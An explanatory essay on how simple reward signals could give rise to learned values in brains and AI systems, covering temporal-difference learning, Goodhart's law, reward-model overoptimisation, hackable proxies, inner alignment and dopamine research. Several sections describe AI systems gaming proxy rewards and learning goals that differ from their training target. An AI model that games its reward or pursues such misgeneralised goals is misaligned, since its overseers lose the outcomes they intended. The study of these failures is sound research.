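# Proxy Rewards and Learned Values: How Human Values Could Arise from Simple Reward Signals

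## What is a reward signal, and how does it differ from what an agent values?

A reward signal is a number, or its equivalent in a brain, that a learning system receives and that changes what the system does later. Sugar on the tongue produces a positive signal, and a burn produces a negative one. In an artificial system, a program usually supplies the number, such as plus one for winning a game of chess and minus one for losing. Reinforcement learning is the study of systems that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many of its ideas came from experiments on animals, and it has given neuroscientists a model of reward. It has also become one of the main ways of training AI systems.

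Human brains learn partly from simple reward signals, such as those triggered by taste and touch. Yet people also come to value things that aren't simple sensations, such as friendship, honesty and the lives their children will lead after their parents die. How simple signals could produce such values, and how far the values may depart from the signals, are questions for neuroscience and philosophy. They also matter to anyone who trains an AI system on a score and hopes the system will end up pursuing what the score stands for.

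### A monkey at a fork

A monkey comes each morning to a fork in a forest track. The left-hand path runs past a white boulder to a tree with sweet fruit, and the right-hand path leads to nothing edible. The situations the monkey can be in (at the fork, at the boulder, at the tree) are its states. Its policy is its way of choosing an action in each state. At first, the monkey turns left about half the time. The reward function is the rule that computes the reward signal from what is happening. Here it gives 1 for sweetness on the tongue and 0 for anything else. Before the monkey has learned anything, its genes specify the circuitry that computes this signal, which makes it an innate reward.

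In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out that an animal always generates its reward signals internally, so the usual textbook diagram, in which the environment gives the learner a reward, is misleading when applied to animals. When an animal eats a fruit, for example, the reward signal is generated inside the animal and is distinct from the fruit itself.

The monkey's difficulty is delay. Sweetness arrives some time after the left turn that led to it, and many other things happened in between. Credit assignment is the process that decides which earlier thoughts or actions a reward strengthens. A common solution uses a value estimate, the learner's prediction of the reward still to come from a given state. After each step the learner compares its old prediction with what it has just found out:

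δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

- s is the state the learner has just left, and s′ is the state it has entered.
- r is the reward received on that step.
- V(s) and V(s′) are the value estimates of the two states.
- γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1, which makes distant reward count for less than immediate reward.
- δ (delta) is the reward prediction error, positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse.

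The learner then moves its estimate V(s) part of the way towards the new information by adding αδ, where α is the learning rate. In this example, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and every estimate starts at zero.

On the first trip the monkey walks from the boulder to the tree. It gets no reward and predicts none, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Then it eats, the trip ends, and δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The tree's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trip the walk from boulder to tree still brings no reward, but the tree now has a value, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the boulder's value rises by half of that, to 0.225.

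| Trip | Error on reaching the tree | Boulder's value afterwards | Error on eating | Tree's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.125 | 0.94 |

With more trips, the tree's value approaches 1 and the boulder's approaches 0.9. By then the fruit produces almost no error, because the monkey expects it. If the monkey comes across the boulder unexpectedly, the error occurs then instead. Dopamine neurons shift their firing in much the same way.

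The fork also gains value. On the third trip, turning left takes the monkey to a boulder already worth 0.225, which gives an error of about 0.2. That error can strengthen the act of turning left as well as raise the fork's value. The right-hand path never produces a positive error. All of this depends on the term γV(s′). The older Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning (1972) compared only the reward delivered on a trial with the reward predicted, so it could not account for one cue gaining value by predicting another, as the textbook *Neurobiology of Sensation and Reward* (2011) explains.

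### Two meanings of "value"

A reinforcement-learning researcher would now call the boulder a high-value state, which means only that reward tends to follow it. In ordinary English, the phrase sounds as if the monkey treasured the boulder.

In everyday use, a person's values are what she cares about. This can mean everything she wants or only what she would name if asked for her deepest values, a distinction made in one reply in the online discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* The term "learned values" falls between the two and covers what a person, animal or trained system has come to pursue across situations. Someone's love of hill-walking counts even if she would never list it among her principles, but a passing craving for crisps does not.

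Confusing reward with a forecast of reward causes problems even in formal models. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice pick vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy, in which case a good assistant would look for a healthier ice cream. Common methods of inferring a reward function from people's choices cannot distinguish these cases, because people choose partly based on the consequences they expect.

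The mistake can greatly reduce the true reward a learner earns, as Marklund and colleagues prove for an environment with three states. The learner starts in a waiting state with reward 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. It then reaches a stepping stone with reward −1, where it can stay or move on to the real goal, which has a large reward. From the goal it returns to the waiting state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and an attempt to leave succeeds one time in a hundred. A full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 99, a little under 1 per step. Now suppose a faulty reward function gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, because people correctly see it as a promising place to be. Under the faulty function, staying there earns 5 per step, while going round earns about 1. The learner therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.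 The theorem covers only this small environment, but the researchers expect similar trouble wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and the merely promising ones are easy to stay in.

### Two chains and two gaps

Reward is the middle link of a chain, and the chain has a biological and an engineered version.

| | Aim behind the reward | Reward | What the learner comes to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
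| Biology | Reproductive success | Innate reward | A person's learned values |
| Engineering | A designer's aim | A reward function | A trained system's goals |

"Aim" is a figure of speech in the biological row, because natural selection kept the reward circuitry of animals that left descendants. In both rows, the reward can fail to match the aim, and the learner can pursue something other than the reward.

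The gap between aim and reward exists before any learning starts. Sweetness was a good enough sign of nourishment for our ancestors, but a sweetener with no calories also tastes sweet. The reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, and proxies tend to fail under strong optimisation (Goodhart's law). But a reward that differs from the aim can sometimes serve the aim better than one that matches it. Singh and colleagues simulated agents that lived for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The team tried 3,240 reward functions. The obvious one, which rewarded agents only for not being hungry, did very poorly. The best one also penalised thirst, as did every other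 function that outperformed all those based on fitness alone.

Rewarding a means helped here, though it was disastrous on the stepping stone. The difference seems to depend on the amount of reward. Fitness in the simulation peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly on either side. Functions that made relief from thirst too rewarding kept agents hydrated but lowered their fitness. The search found the right amount by measuring the fitness each function produced, which a designer cannot do when the goal is hard to measure.

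An agent can learn a goal that differs from its reward even when the reward function contains no mistake. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary maze-running system that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward there. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the system might competently go to either a door or a red object.

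Steven Byrnes, a researcher who uses the brain as a model for AI safety problems, gives a human example in *Reward Function Design*. Many people refuse an addictive drug they have never tried. The innate reward for taking it would be high, but they estimate its value as low and act on that estimate. I think this example separates reward from value less clearly than it seems to, because someone good at predicting their lifetime reward might also refuse the drug, since addiction ruins later pleasures.

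A designer can narrow the gap between aim and reward by rewriting the reward function. That would not fix the gap between reward and learned goals in the maze-runner, whose designer needs more varied mazes or some way to inspect what the system has learned. AI researchers call the first problem outer alignment and the second inner alignment, but they apply the terms to biology in two ways. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as the training process and human goals as its product, so the whole gap between reproductive success and a person's values is a single inner alignment problem. They present this only as an "evocative analogy". Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), instead compares the genome to code that a programmer writes, innate reward to the reward function, and a lifetime of learning to training. The chains in the table follow his version because it includes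 innate reward.

The essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* argues that the division doesn't help. It says that a loss function, the score that training minimises, shapes a network as a chisel shapes a statue, without having to look like the result. The thirst penalty worked this way. The comparison seems right as a warning against assuming that a good reward function must spell out the goal. But we still need to know what values a given reward will produce, which is the question about the gap between reward and learned values. Byrnes himself adds that the two problems blur when the reward depends on what the learner is thinking as well as on what it does.

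### The puzzle

In machine learning, a researcher writes the reward function by hand, but an animal's environment doesn't supply one. The animal receives only sensory observations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and must work out their worth for itself. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) call this the reward paradox. Evolution can supply part of the answer through fixed circuits for needs like hunger, but Juechems and Summerfield doubt that such circuits explain why a hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian.

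*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes two requirements for reward in people that seem to conflict. Reward should be simple enough for innate circuitry to produce, and it should also be what people are ultimately trying to get. If reward is the innate signal, then science and love are merely means to stimulation. If it is the achievement of acquired goals, such as fairness or the well-being of one's children, then we need to explain how people acquired those goals without already having a target to learn from. The paper proposes that the signal is evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. This allows a person to discount a signal she knows to be misleading. But the paper also concedes that ordinary prediction-error learning goes wrong if the signal misleads systematically, as when sugar stands in for healthy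 eating, and innate rewards include many such cases.

Under the prediction-error formula, a value estimate fades when rewards no longer support it. If the monkey's tree stops fruiting, its value, which was 1 after long experience, drops to 0.5 after one empty visit, then to 0.25, then to 0.125. Byrnes applies the point to spiders. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to a large spider in view, but they have no direct way to detect that a person merely believes one is nearby. If only the sight triggered the negative reward, people would soon learn to avoid it by shutting their eyes.

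People's concern for absent friends does not fade the way the value of a barren tree does. A grandmother may save for years towards an education that will begin after her death. She will never taste or touch anything as a result of it, and her genes built no concept of a university into the circuitry that computes her innate rewards.

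## When does pursuing a proxy stop serving the goal behind it?

An animal cannot learn from the number of its great-grandchildren, because they arrive after it has died. Its reward has to depend on something its body can detect, such as sweetness, so the reward is a proxy. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell et al., 2023) argues that almost any system with a complicated goal ends up relying on proxies. Such a system usually can't observe its goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action, and it has to rank its options on a single scale to choose consistently.

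Even a goal that is easy to measure can make a poor reward, as Singh, Lewis and Barto found with the thirst penalty. In another of their simulations, food came in boxes that stayed empty for the first half of an agent's life. The best reward functions still rewarded agents for opening boxes, so the agents already had the habit when food appeared. A learner with unlimited time and memory could work out from fitness alone which intermediate steps increase it, but a short-lived learner that works by trial and error cannot, so rewarding those steps directly helps it.

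### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version of his law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

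Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. A monkey that picks the sweetest of a hundred fruits is selecting partly for nourishment and partly for anything else that makes a fruit taste sweet. The fruit it picks will usually be nourishing, but less so than its taste suggests.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes beyond the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. Supernormal stimuli, which are artificial objects that trigger an instinctive response more strongly than the natural object does, work this way. Niko Tinbergen described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant model egg instead of their own. Herring gull chicks, which beg by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head.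 Among real eggs, a larger one may well have been better to sit on. No oystercatcher ever laid an egg as large as the model, so there was no selection pressure for an upper limit on the response.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Many birds come into breeding condition as the days lengthen, because long days and plentiful insects both come with spring. Lengthening the day in an aviary with a lamp does not produce more insects.

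Adversarial Goodhart requires someone or something that gains by gaming the proxy. John and colleagues give an example from pregnancy in primates. The mother's body originally used luteinising hormone as a sign that an early embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved chorionic gonadotropin, a hormone that mimics it. Over many rounds of selection, embryos came to produce enormous quantities of it, and mothers came to require them. This happened without any embryo planning it, because those that made more of the hormone were more likely to survive.

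### How much of a high score is error?

The regressional form is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose each option has a proxy score

U = G + X

where G is how well the option serves the goal and X is an error. Let G and X be independent, and let each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose an option scores 4. G and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so neither can be expected to have contributed more than the other. Their expected values must add up to 4, so each is 2. In general the expected goal is half the proxy score.

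If the error has a different spread, the goal's share of the score changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula, which for variables with mean zero is

E[G | U = u] = u × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

The left-hand side is the expected value of the goal among options with proxy score u, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error's standard deviation is three times the goal's instead of equal to it, the share falls from a half to a tenth.

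Here, selecting harder on the proxy still raises the goal value, though the gap between the two widens. The best-scoring of 100 options averages about 3.5 on the proxy and 1.8 on the goal. The best-scoring of 10,000 averages 5.4 on the proxy and 2.7 on the goal.

This reassuring result depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A normal distribution has light tails, so extreme values become rare very quickly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. If the goal is distributed as before but the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³, an error above 10 occurs once in a thousand options, compared with about once in 10²³ for a goal value above 10.

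| Options kept: proxy score above | Average goal with normal error | Average goal with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, moderate selection improves the goal, but stricter selection undoes the improvement. Almost every option that scores above 100 does so because of one huge error. The error is independent of the goal, so a huge error reveals almost nothing about how good these options are. Their expected goal value is therefore close to 0, the average for an option picked at random.

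Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the expected goal returns to its unselected average as the threshold rises, whenever the goal and the error are independent, the goal has a finite mean, and the error's tail is heavy enough and sufficiently heavier than the goal's. "Catastrophic" here means only that all the optimisation achieves nothing. They also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal instead rises without limit as the threshold rises.

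The middle rows of the table are arguably more worrying than the limit, because a higher score there predicts a worse result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the strong Goodhart's law. The paper finds a negative correlation between measure and goal among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. When the error is normally distributed, it finds only a very weak version of the law.

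Independence is a strong assumption. For instance, sweetness might be most misleading among the least nourishing fruits. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate the assumption, and warn that the obvious ways of relaxing it tend to make their positive results false. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation that doesn't assume independence.

### Staying close to the starting point

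One way to limit the damage is to optimise the proxy without letting behaviour change much. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. They usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts from its original version. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift in units called nats. It is zero when the two versions give every output the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart.

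Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model can defeat the penalty for diverging from the original language model. Suppose the original model produces a certain odd output once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. Training that makes this output appear once in a thousand attempts raises the average score by about 10. The divergence is less than 0.01 nats, compared with about 6 for picking the best of 1,000 samples. True quality hardly changes, because the other 999 outputs in a thousand are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores have a heavy tail, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence.

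They then looked for heavy tails in real reward models. Starling, a model with seven billion parameters, scored 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. A targeted search found strings with higher scores, but the chat model was astronomically unlikely to produce them. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so the disaster in the theorem may not be automatic. But they do not guarantee light-tailed errors, and the test covered only two reward models, both small by the standards of 2026.

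### Proxies that nobody could game

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when, if ever, a designer could choose a proxy that never conflicts with the goal. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

Suppose a monkey divides its day between eating, watching for predators and resting. The true reward is 1 for each hour of eating and 1 for each hour of watching, but the proxy counts only the eating. If the monkey watches for two fewer hours and spends one of them eating and the other resting, the proxy rises by 1 and the true reward falls by 1, so this proxy is hackable.

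A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the reward function sets the weights. If two reward functions rank any policies differently, some small change in those frequencies almost always raises expected reward under one function and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy is available, including those that choose at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are when the true reward is indifferent between all policies or when the proxy is, which makes the proxy useless for choosing between them.

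This result is less damaging to proxies than it sounds, because the definition is very strict. Any reversal between two available policies counts, however small, even if a learner would never move from one to the other. The thirst penalty is hackable in this sense, since an agent could drink so much that it neglects food, yet the penalty made the simulated agents fitter. The result also depends on how many policies are available. Skalse and colleagues showed that unhackable pairs of nontrivial reward functions exist for a finite set of policies. If the monkey could only rest all day or split the day evenly between eating and watching, rewarding only the eating would do no harm. A designer therefore has to know both whether the proxy can conflict with the goal and how far a particular optimiser will push the proxy.

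### Measuring the turning point

Gao and colleagues measured this for language models in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this model, then trained smaller reward models, from three million to three billion parameters, to predict the labels. These smaller models were the proxies, and the team optimised a language model against them in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to raise its proxy score.

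In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain from optimisation, and β describes how quickly the gain wears off. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held for values up to 60,000.

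Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned hardly anything. Larger language models did not over-optimise sooner. A six-billion-parameter model reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this finding was sensitive to their settings.

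Normal, independent errors cannot produce a curve that turns down, because under the formula for E[G | U = u] the expected value of the goal always rises with the proxy. Either the errors had a different distribution or another form of Goodhart's law also contributed, and we can't tell which from the experiment. The gold standard was a network from the same family as the proxies, so the coefficients may not apply to human judges.

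*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens to the right of the peak when the optimiser is extremely capable. It studies objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. An objective could instead score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best an agent can do with a policy chosen in total ignorance, such as a robot run by an untrained network, which would probably fall over and lie there. The second is what happens when an agent that knows the world perfectly maximises a reward function unrelated to what anyone wants. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these baselines.

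Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which virtually any fixed objective of this type leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. The designer could prevent this by improving the objective, but that would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes, which matches the hump in the 2022 curves.

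The result depends heavily on three conditions. First, nearly all possible outcomes must be close to worthless compared with the present, so that a perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong target will probably reach a bad one. Second, the designer's proxy cannot use knowledge of the particular environment beyond what the true preferences already reveal, so the designer cannot spot a loophole in advance and close it. Third, the agent must find the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, and a trained system may not be searching for that policy.

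### One mechanism or several?

Economists, biologists and computer scientists mostly discovered these failures separately and gave them different names. John and colleagues argue that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, underlies them all. In their account, a regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. When this feedback has real consequences for the agents, and some ways of raising the proxy serve the goal less well than others, the agents are pushed towards the easiest ways of raising it, whether or not they intend to game it.

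John and colleagues take their example from institutions from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who wanted fewer rats paid one cent for each tail. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some residents began to breed rats for the bounty. In the brain, the regulator is the circuitry that sets priorities among behaviours, the agents are neural representations of actions and stimuli, and the proxy is dopamine. John and colleagues present addiction as a failure of this proxy. Their evolutionary examples include marsupials that bear more young than they have teats. One observer saw 18 newborn opossums reach a pouch with 13 teats. Speed in reaching a teat is a proxy for general quality, and newborns have evolved very strong forearms, possibly at the expense of the rest of the body.

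The pressure doesn't have to end in failure, because selection also acts on the regulator. If a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, staff may keep calls too short to sell anything, but a firm that lets this go on too long goes bankrupt.

One of the 20 commentaries printed with the article denied that some of its biological examples are failures. A peahen that mates with a long-tailed male will have sons that other peahens prefer. If her goal is to have many grandchildren, tail length predicts it well, even if the sons are less healthy. The newborn opossum is also a future mother, so selection should favor the forearms that serve it best over its whole life.

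Braganza, John and colleagues (2024), in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, reply that a proxy fails or succeeds only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent. What helps one peahen's line may harm the population. They imagine a neighbouring island where a predator catches the males with the longest tails. Other things being equal, the peafowl there waste less energy on display and are fitter on average. This answers the objection. But if the same tail is a success for one goal and a failure for another, the claim that proxies tend to fail can't be tested unless someone fixes the goal in advance. The officials in Hanoi had done so, but biologists have to choose the goal for peahens, and they disagree about it.

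The psychologist Bruce Burns raised a different objection in his commentary on John and colleagues. Mental shortcuts also replace a hard question with an easy one. For instance, people judge how common something is by how readily examples come to mind, so heavy news coverage can make a rare event seem common. But the shortcut does not get worse with use. Burns suggests this is because a person's memory has no goals that conflict with those of her decision-making. The people of Hanoi, by contrast, wanted the income more than they wanted fewer rats. On this view, the remedy is often to align the goals of regulator and agent rather than look for a better proxy.

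In their reply, Braganza and colleagues doubt that shortcuts belong in the theory. They want to keep treating proxies as numbers on a scale, which connects the theory to the mathematics of optimisation. They also distinguish open failure, in which a proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to optimisation, from closed failure, in which optimisation makes the proxy worse. A misleading shortcut looks like open failure, though they do not classify it that way.

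Burns's explanation, a conflict of goals, fits the rat hunt and the embryos' hormone, but a proxy can also fail without one. Nobody was working against the oystercatcher's interests when it chose the giant egg, and best-of-n sampling lowered the gold reward just by picking the highest proxy scores. The single mechanism is also less unified than it first appears. If errors are normally distributed, the expected value of the goal stays at half the proxy score however strong the selection, but this relationship no longer holds when errors are heavy-tailed. John and colleagues concede that they do not know what a formal model of their mechanism would look like. For now, "proxy failure" seems more useful as a list of things to check than as a law for predicting when a proxy will fail.

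All these accounts include something that pushes the proxy upwards. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest score, and Marklund and colleagues define their agent as maximising expected proxy reward. A reward signal also strengthens whatever preceded it, but a learner trained this way need not seek the most reward. John and colleagues mention people who choose the sweetener aspartame because it has so few calories, and who enjoy the reward while avoiding the energy it evolved to signal. Whether a learner optimises its reward is a separate question from how well that reward would serve the goal if it did.

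## What does the brain's reward circuitry respond to?

Reward, r, is only one term in the prediction-error formula, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Neuroscientists have spent three decades studying brain cells whose activity resembles the whole error, δ. The reward term has to come from other circuits, which register things like sugar, injury or thirst.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to change how other neurons respond and how strongly they connect. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the firing of dopamine neurons in macaques with the prediction-error formula. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (2020) recounts that the neurons fired faster when a monkey got juice it did not expect. Once a visual cue reliably came before the juice, they responded to the cue instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive,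 their firing dropped. This pattern matches the formula, which gives a positive error for unexpected juice, zero for expected juice and a negative error for missing juice. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons behaved this way.

Recordings alone couldn't show that dopamine causes learning, and *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) describes the earlier evidence as almost entirely correlational. That changed with optogenetics, in which researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and switch them on or off with a laser. Steinberg and colleagues used it in 2013 to study an effect called blocking. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts sugar learns almost nothing about a second cue presented with the tone, because it already expects the sugar and the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0.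 When the team added an artificial burst of dopamine activity, the rats did learn about the second cue.

Other researchers found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons acted like a negative prediction error. In an experiment with monkeys, one picture preceded juice and another preceded juice plus optogenetic stimulation of dopamine neurons. The monkeys came to prefer the second picture within 20 to 25 repetitions, as *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) reports.

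The brain also has to subtract one value estimate from the next. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found evidence that innate wiring does this. In untrained mice, they stimulated a class of cells in the nucleus accumbens, a dopamine-receiving region in the lower (ventral) part of the striatum. Dopamine neurons fired briefly when the stimulation began, fell slightly below their normal rate while it continued, and dipped when it stopped. If the stimulated cells' activity represents V and γ is 0.9, the formula gives the same pattern. The error is 0.9 when V jumps from 0 to 1, 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 while V stays at 1, and −1 when V falls back to 0.

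Campbell and colleagues also trained mice with an odour followed by dopamine stimulation instead of a natural reward. Their dopamine neurons gradually began to respond to the odour, but only about 5% as strongly as to unexpected water. The local circuit can apparently learn a prediction by itself, though natural rewards seem to involve something the stimulation did not reproduce.

### Challenges to the prediction-error account

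*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what preceded it. Its model depends on how often a cue came before a reward, compared with chance, whereas prediction-error learning depends on how often reward follows the cue. Suppose a drop of juice follows each of ten bell rings, and another ninety drops arrive without a bell. The bell predicts juice perfectly but precedes only a tenth of the drops.

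The team ran eleven tests on mice in which the two theories made different predictions. In one, mice new to the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random times, twelve seconds apart on average. Under the prediction-error account, the first drops should cause the largest dopamine response, because the mice do not yet expect any. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the start. In another test, the delay between a tone and its sugar water was lengthened from three seconds to nine. The mice learned to lick later, but their dopamine response to the tone barely changed, whereas discounting of delayed rewards should have reduced it.

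Jeong and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out every version of prediction-error learning. The formula makes predictions only after someone specifies the states, and nobody knows how a mouse's brain divides the seconds between a tone and a drop of sugar.

A later experiment favoured the older theory. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave mice rewards after a cue, plus extra rewards at other times. Responses to the cue fell when the extra rewards came unannounced, but not when a different cue announced them. The backward-looking model seems to predict a fall in both cases, since the original cue precedes a smaller share of the rewards. Prediction-error learning can explain the difference, because unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting, so the cue brings less of an improvement.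 *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as alike, which would preserve what they had learned about the first.

The speed of learning is harder for the standard account to explain. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, paired a tone with sugar water either about once a minute or about once every ten minutes. Mice in the first group needed 94 pairings on average to learn, and those in the second needed only 8.8, so the total training time was about the same, between one and a half and two hours. In the formula, the modeller chooses the learning rate α. One could make it proportional to the time between rewards, but the theory doesn't require this. A model in which each reward triggers a search for its causes does predict the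 pattern.

Some dopamine signals seem to have nothing to do with reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. At the rear of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse turned away from the side of the brain being recorded. The response shrank as the mouse came to make the same turn reliably for a given sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar sound replaced the usual one. The response didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. Artificial stimulation there made mice more likely to repeat the action they had just paired with a sound. The same team did find reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum, but the results from the rear of the striatum mean that repetition can strengthen a behaviour with no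 further contribution from reward.

The formula's single discount, γ, also looks too simple, because different dopamine neurons discount delayed rewards at different rates. With γ = 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 1.52 after five steps are both worth about 0.9. With γ = 0.5, they are worth 0.5 and about 0.05. A brain that combines both estimates can tell a small reward soon from a larger one later. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into an algorithm that learns the sizes and delays of future rewards together. The algorithm extends prediction-error learning and keeps its central idea.

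A more basic challenge comes from experiments in which rats learned that one neutral cue predicts another. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine tracked errors in these predictions too, although neither cue had any value. In earlier experiments, reported in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), rats learned what followed cues paired with artificial dopamine bursts, but the cues did not gain value. So a burst of dopamine may sometimes teach an animal what to expect without making the cue attractive.

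Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either greatly improve the original theory or abandon it. The link between dopamine and learning looks secure, and signals resembling reward prediction errors are among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Whether one formula describes what dopamine does across the brain is less certain. In Jeong and colleagues' rival model, some stimuli matter to an animal innately, and the animal learns what causes them. Both theories therefore need innate circuits that pick out those stimuli.

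### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn their content and parts that get it from the genes. His Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its outputs are useless at first but improve with experience. His Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its innate circuits run some behaviours directly and send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another largely because their Steering Subsystems send different signals to similar learning systems.

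The dopamine circuit spans the striatum and the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem. The striatum supplies a learned estimate of value, and dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to changes in that estimate.

The Steering Subsystem also has its own sensory processing. An innate detector is a gene-specified circuit that responds to a simple sensory pattern. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, reacts to cues such as movement and faces before the visual cortex has finished processing the scene. In mice, a dark shape expanding overhead, like a swooping bird, activates a circuit that makes the animal run without any training. This detector produces an action because a mouse may not survive long enough to learn from a mistake.

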